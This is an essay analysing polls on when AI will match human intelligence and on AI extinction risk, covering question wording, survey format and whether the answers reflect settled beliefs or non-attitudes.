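In American experiments published in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser randomly gave some respondents an explicit "no opinion" option and left it out for others. Offering it raised the share without an opinion, often by about 20 points. The balance among people who did take a side usually changed much less. If the same holds for questions about AI, dropping the "don't know" answers is a reasonable way to compare a poll that offered the option with one that didn't. That would leave most of the gap between 22% and 61% in Morning Consult's two polls unexplained, since the 22% rises only to 31%.

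The results also depend on who is asked the follow-up question. Axios reports that 54% of those who thought humans would lose control of AI expected it within five years. That figure excludes everyone who doubted it would happen at all. Since 65% of adults thought it would happen, about 35% of all adults expected it within five years.

The share of respondents answering "never" varied less between polls than the share answering "already". In Public First's poll, 9% said "never", compared with 15% in YouGov's poll about computers, and 15% chose "not at all likely" in Rethink Priorities' poll. But the way respondents can give this answer still affects how many do. Far fewer of the Sentience Institute's respondents ruled out sentient AI when they had to type a code to do so than when they could choose a plain answer. The same people answered both questions, so the sample and the date cannot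 explain the difference.

### The same words, different results

Polls with identical wording can also disagree, so wording can't be assumed to explain every remaining difference between polls. In three polls from June and July 2023, Americans read the one-sentence statement about extinction risk from AI that researchers and company heads had signed in May. According to AI Impacts, 55% agreed with it in YouGov's own poll, 59% in Rethink Priorities' and 70% in a poll that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute.

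The 15-point gap between the lowest and highest figures is far larger than chance would produce. The institute polled voters rather than all adults, and its questionnaire included brief arguments about AI policy, which could have made respondents more worried if the arguments came before the statement. The gap is more than half the range in the "already" answers, even though respondents here judged the same sentence. Dreksler, Law and colleagues conclude from their review that survey results depend heavily on sampling, timing and how pollsters frame the question.

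Pollsters can separate these influences only by splitting one sample at random and giving each group a different wording. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

### YouGov's test of three pause questions

YouGov ran such a test in its follow-up poll of 7–11 April 2023, after its question about a six-month pause in AI development had drawn criticism. The original question mentioned the technology leaders' letter and its warning about the risks, but none of the arguments against a pause. YouGov randomly assigned each of the 1,000 respondents to one of three versions:

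| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal alone | 57% | 22% |
| With the letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| With the letter, its warning and critics' objections | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The differences were small, but each group had only about 333 people, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions is more than 7 points. The test rules out a dramatic effect, but its results are consistent with the letter and its warning having raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by 3.

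YouGov used the same wording, which mentioned the letter and its warning, in two polls. Support for a pause was 69% on 3 April and 61% a few days later. That 8-point fall is twice the largest difference between the three versions of the question and slightly more than chance would explain. YouGov notes that the earlier poll came shortly after the letter. In the later poll, YouGov also asked about the pause after a series of questions on human extinction, and surveyed citizens rather than all adults.

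We also can't infer much from this result about questions on timing, because all three versions described the same proposal and differed only in the accompanying arguments. The timing questions were about different events, namely AI matching a human, AI surpassing people and the creation of AGI. People probably wouldn't give the same date for all of them.

Another result from the April follow-up better illustrates how context can affect answers. Early in the poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but later 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. The second figure shouldn't be higher, because anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons is also worried about extinction. YouGov's explanation is that naming a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. Public First's nine imaginary news stories, which seem to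 have come just before its question about human-level AI, could have had the same effect.

### AI researchers are sensitive to wording too

AI researchers also give inconsistent dates when the wording changes, so the public's unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

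An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better should be able to do every occupation. Both questions asked researchers to consider what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. Even so, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The questions differed in more than the choice between "tasks" and "occupations". Before researchers forecast the automation of occupations, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious, while thinking about nuclear war seems to have made YouGov's respondents more worried. Only the question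 about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

Another experiment in the same survey tested the effect of the question's format. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the researchers how likely machines were to reach a milestone by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed dates and 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

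The question format doubled the forecast, adding 17 years. That is more than the 13 years by which the researchers' combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The shift between years was still real, since even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of the public asked only about fixed dates, which produces later forecasts among researchers than asking for a number of years. Zhang and Dafoe compared the public's forecast of 2026 with researchers' forecast of 2061, which came from a survey that used both formats. If the public reacts to the format in the same way, asking for a number of years would have made its forecast even earlier. This difference in wording can't explain why the public expected high-level machine intelligence so much sooner than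 researchers did, and it may have made the gap look smaller than it was.

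## Whether the answers express settled beliefs

Changes of wording moved even AI researchers' forecasts by decades, so the public's dates may not reflect firm beliefs either. In September 2023, AI Impacts argued that they didn't. The public's expected time to human-level AI was nominally about five years, which is also the median that Pauketat and colleagues found. AI Impacts called this "implausibly short" in light of three other things about the public:

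- In response to open-ended questions, people didn't seem to think AI would be transformative soon.
- They thought many other issues and threats were more important than AI.
- Most didn't expect AI to automate their own job soon.

One argument is that anyone who really expected human-level AI within five years would also expect upheaval, treat AI as a leading issue and worry about their job. Most people did none of these things, so on this argument they did not really expect human-level AI that soon.

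Poll totals describe the public as a whole, so they may not show whether any one person holds inconsistent beliefs. If *a*% of people hold one view and *b*% hold another, the percentage who hold both is at least *a* + *b* − 100. In Public First's American poll, 42% thought human-level AI existed or would by the end of 2029, and 55% of workers did not think AI could do their job better within a decade. These figures add up to less than 100, so even if workers answered the first question like everyone else, it's possible that nobody held both views, and the totals alone don't show that the public was inconsistent.

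### Non-attitudes

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described how survey answers can fail to express settled beliefs. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people changed sides from one interview to the next. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, a small minority seemed to have a lasting opinion and everyone else seemed to answer at random. Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people without an opinion made up on the spot to oblige the interviewer.

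Political scientists have argued ever since about how common this is. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on public policy. It argued, in part, that a real attitude can produce somewhat different answers at different times. For example, someone who thinks AI will match people "fairly soon" might choose the 2020s one month and the 2030s the next.

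Answers about human-level AI may well be non-attitudes, meaning answers with no settled belief behind them. In Public First's American poll, 17% said they knew nothing at all about AI and 43% said they knew a little, yet 83% gave an answer when asked when AI would be as smart as a human. So at least 43% of adults (60 + 83 − 100), about half of those who answered, gave an answer despite saying they knew at most a little about AI.

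People can have firm views about things they barely understand, so ignorance doesn't prove that an answer expresses no settled belief. Converse also looked for constraint, his term for when a person's opinion on one question helps to predict their opinion on a related one. The three premises provide a test of constraint.

### Did people expect AI to change much?

The first premise is the weakest. When Fox News asked voters for their reactions to AI in May 2023, the common answers were fear (16%), general dislike (11%) and concern or distrust (8%), according to AI Impacts. Dupont and colleagues quote similar comments from Britons, such as "It's exciting, but also scary." These answers contain no forecast of a transformation, but a question about feelings is unlikely to elicit one.

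The same Fox News poll also asked how much AI would change life in the United States over the next few years. "A lot" and "some" each got 43%, and only 12% expected little or no change. As early as 2017, 76% of Americans told Gallup that AI would fundamentally change how people work and live within ten years. Changing life "a lot" could still mean much less than human-level AI would bring, but most respondents in both polls expected more than a little change.

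### Other issues mattered more

AI was a low priority for most people polled in 2023. AI Impacts reports that fewer than 1% of Americans named it as the most important problem that year. When Public First asked about seven dangers over the next fifty years, AI ranked sixth for worry, ahead of only an asteroid strike. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Its estimate was 68% in June, from a new sample surveyed after AI researchers and company heads had publicly warned of extinction from AI.

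People can expect human-level AI soon without worrying about it. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm than good. People who expected more harm tended to worry more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and believing that AI would surpass human intelligence. Low worry is therefore weak evidence that someone doubts AI will surpass human intelligence.

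Public First's poll tests more directly whether people were calm because they thought advanced AI was a long way off. It asked respondents who put the risk of advanced AI causing human extinction within a hundred years at less than 1% why they thought the risk was so low. Dupont and colleagues report that only 9% of the Americans in this group, and 12% of the Britons, said that nobody would develop advanced AI in that time. A much more common reason, chosen by 53% of the Americans, was that something else was more likely to destroy civilization.

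Respondents could select several reasons, and people tend to tick too few boxes on such questions. A hundred years is also a long time, so respondents could have expected human-level AI to be fifty years away. The answers still suggest that low concern about AI had more to do with other dangers than with doubts about the technology.

### Their own jobs

The third premise is barely true. In Public First's polls, 45% of American workers and 40% of British workers thought that at some point in the next decade AI could do their job better than they could. Among the Americans, 36% thought it couldn't and 19% weren't sure.

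The American figure is close to what we would expect from the dates people gave for human-level AI. If the 14% who chose the 2030s expected it at dates spread evenly over the decade, about 46% of adults thought that human-level AI already existed or would exist by March 2033. Taken at face value, the public's view of AI in general is consistent with workers' view of their own jobs.

The match breaks down within groups:

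| Group | Workers who thought AI could do their job better within ten years | Adults who thought AI as smart as a human already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 52% | 24% |
| Women | 37% | 32% |
| Graduates | 50% | 23% |
| Non-graduates | 42% | 30% |
| Aged 18–24 | 65% | 27% |
| Aged 55–64 | 21% | 30% |

Women and people without degrees were more likely than men and graduates to think AI was already as smart as a human, but less likely to think it could do their job. Among people aged 55 to 64, more thought AI had *already* matched human intelligence than thought it could outdo them at work by 2033. (The first column covers only workers, and just 163 of them were in this age group, but the gap is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.)

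Many people apparently didn't connect the two questions, though some of the difference between their answers may be reasonable. An AI could be as smart as a human and still be unable to fix a roof or lift a patient, and "better than you" is a higher bar than "as smart as a human".

Asking about a later date barely changed the answers about jobs. When Public First asked the same workers about "the distant future", 47% said yes, only 2 points more than for the next decade. Dupont and colleagues conclude that many of the skeptics think AI will never be able to do their job. That seems right, so the job question mostly measures whether people think AI could ever do their work, and is a poor check on whether they expect human-level AI in five years or in thirty.

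Many workers also expected to stay employed if an AI could do their current job better. In that case, 33% expected to oversee the AI and 32% to take on other responsibilities, while 29% expected the job to disappear completely. So a person could sincerely expect human-level AI soon and still feel secure at work, even if they were wrong about the economics.

### Extinction, with and without a date

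YouGov's follow-up poll in April 2023 asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. A Rethink Priorities poll the same month found that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years.

The fall from 22% to 9% is encouraging because the same people answered both questions. They noticed the time limit and adjusted their answers in the sensible direction, which people choosing at random wouldn't do. The comparison with 44% is less direct because the two pollsters used different samples and scales.

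The 44% looks less meaningful next to YouGov's other results. A quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 36% thought the same of a global inability to have children. A fair number of people seem willing to call almost any catastrophe "somewhat likely" if a pollster suggests it.

In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Rethink Priorities also found that older people thought extinction from AI less likely, so the age difference can't be pure noise. But the gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasions, and there was none for nuclear weapons. Young people's greater concern about AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to take exotic threats seriously more than any particular belief about AI.

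### A modest idea of human intelligence

A defender of the public's short timelines could accept nearly all of this and still deny that respondents made up their answers. Perhaps people had a coherent idea of an AI "as smart as a human", but a much less demanding one than AI Impacts had in mind. If ChatGPT meets their standard, they can reasonably say that human-level AI exists or is close, worry about other things, and expect to keep their jobs.

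Straight after the question about dates, Public First asked which abilities an AI would need before respondents would call it as smart as a human:

| Requirement | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation with a human | 47% | 46% |
| Feel emotions | 45% | 49% |
| Be capable of creativity | 43% | 44% |
| Discover a new scientific idea | 40% | 37% |

In the American poll, 28% also chose making new art and 23% chose writing a poem. By March 2023, ChatGPT could hold a conversation and write a poem, and image generators could make new art. Creativity is more debatable, but 35% of Americans thought AI tools could already produce interesting creative writing at a human level.

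Answers to Public First's question about which creature the most advanced AI resembled seem to support the same conclusion. The most common answers among Americans were "don't know" (30%) and a human adult (29%).

At most 30% of adults had a standard for human-level intelligence that existing AI could have met. Respondents could tick several requirements, and presumably an AI had to satisfy all the ones they ticked. A quarter ticked none, because they didn't know or thought an AI could never be as smart as a human. Another 45% ticked "feel emotions", which few people would have thought ChatGPT could do, given that only 8% thought the most advanced AI could feel pain.

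Some of that 30% must also have wanted a new scientific idea. If they were as likely to want one as everyone else who ticked a requirement, excluding those who did leaves about 14%. A modest standard could therefore account for between half and all of the 28% who answered "already". This rough estimate may be too high, because people who had just said that human-level AI existed had a reason to choose requirements that existing AI could meet.

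Many Americans also had high expectations for harder tasks, such as producing a new scientific discovery. Seventeen percent thought AI could already do this at a human level, and roughly another 28% thought it would be able to within ten years. Together that is about 45%, again close to the share who expected human-level AI by 2033. Adding the figures assumes that the second question covered only abilities people hadn't already ticked, as Dupont and colleagues describe for the British poll.

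The reply that respondents had a modest standard in mind explains much of what AI Impacts found implausible. It doesn't explain why the people most likely to answer "already" were among the least likely to think AI could do their job, or why women chose "already" more often than men but "human adult" less often. Nor does it explain why the "already" share varied so much with the question's format, since a person with a clear standard should apply it whatever answers are listed. The Sentience Institute's respondents also expected AGI before human-level AI, which is hard to explain by any standard.

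"Never" may be the most settled answer. In Public First's poll, older people were more likely than younger ones to rule out human-level AI on both questions that allowed that answer. They were also more likely to say AI could never be conscious (23% of the oldest group, compared with 8% of the youngest). Many of the skeptics seem to have had a view of what machines are that they could apply to each new question.

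I think AI Impacts was right that a five-year median doesn't show that the public expected transformative AI soon, but for a somewhat different reason. Its argument suggests that people's real timelines were longer. The evidence fits better with some people having less capable AI in mind and others having no timeline at all.

### Careless answers and jokes

AI Impacts also suggested that "Lizardman's Constant" might be relatively high in surveys about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander uses this term for the few percent of respondents who will agree to anything, whether from carelessness, mischief or real eccentricity. He took the name from a 2013 poll in which 4% of Americans said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world.

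If the constant were 4% or a little more, it could account for most of the 6% who told YouGov in April 2023 that AI was already more intelligent than people, but only a small part of Public First's 28%.

Few of Public First's respondents can have clicked at random. The question about dates had 11 possible answers, so about an eleventh of any random clickers would have chosen each one. But the share choosing 2100–2199 rounded to 0%, so it was below 0.5%. Random clickers therefore made up less than about 11 × 0.5 = 5.5% of the sample, and they can have added no more than half a percentage point to the share answering "already".

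Unless respondents saw the answers in a different order from the published lists, few of them were carelessly clicking the first answer every time. "Already" came first in the list of dates, but "goldfish" came first in the list of creatures, and only 2% chose it.

Public First also asked how familiar people were with "Panagosha", apparently an invented word included as a check. Twelve percent said they had heard of it, and 5% said they could explain it. Claiming to know something that doesn't exist differs from clicking carelessly, but both make a person's other answers less trustworthy.

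If such people were behind the "already" answers, the groups more likely to claim they had heard of Panagosha should also have been more likely to answer "already". Mostly they weren't. About 20% of people aged 25 to 44 claimed to have heard of Panagosha, compared with 3% of those aged 55 and over, but the "already" share was much the same at every age. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to claim they had heard of it (19% against 7%) but less likely to answer "already". Race was an exception, since Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to do both.

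Pollsters usually screen out careless respondents with attention checks. They tell respondents to choose a particular answer and drop those who don't. Someone clicking at random among five options still has a one-in-five chance of passing each check, so two checks work much better than one. Rethink Priorities lost only 3% of the recruits for its April poll to failed checks, missing consent or unanswered questions. The 10% who answered "already" are a share of those who remained.

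Attention checks don't screen out people who answer as a joke, because they may read every word. They also don't screen out conscientious people who have no opinion, who will pass the check and then invent a date for human-level AI.

Fear of looking foolish could also distort answers. Rethink Priorities tested for this by asking people how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people are more candid about others' views. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People may have been hiding some concern or overestimating everyone else's, but the results show no sign of a large hidden group of alarmed people.

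### Asking the same people again

Stable totals don't show that beliefs are settled. In Public First's polls, the share of Americans expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but people answering at random would also produce similar totals each time. Converse could detect non-attitudes (answers from people with no real opinion) only because interviewers had questioned the same people more than once.

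Studies that ask the same people twice about human-level AI are hard to find, even from 2024 to 2026. The polls that repeated their questions about timing generally drew new samples. The 2018 GovAI survey and its 2023 successor had 775 American respondents in common. Even if these people gave a forecast each time, they could have changed their minds for good reasons over the five years, during which ChatGPT was released. A gap of about a month would be better, because most people would have forgotten their first answer and little would have happened in between.

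The analysis would be simple. Suppose 28% answer "already" in the first interview, and that a fraction *s* of them have a settled view while the rest are guessing. The settled ones all give the same answer again, and 28% of the guessers happen to. The share who repeat the answer is then

*r* = *s* + 0.28(1 − *s*)

which rearranges to *s* = (*r* − 0.28) / 0.72. If 64% repeated "already", half of the original group would have had a settled view. If only 35% did, it would be about a tenth. For people who gave a future date, it would be fairer to count a neighboring period as the same answer, given the argument in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* that real attitudes can vary a little.

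Researchers have to ask people to explain their answers to find out what they meant. Repeated interviews wouldn't show this. Someone could say "already" every month for a year because they were thinking of a pocket calculator. Rethink Priorities called its April 2023 results preliminary for this reason and said it had begun qualitative research into how people think about such questions, to make sure it was measuring "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".
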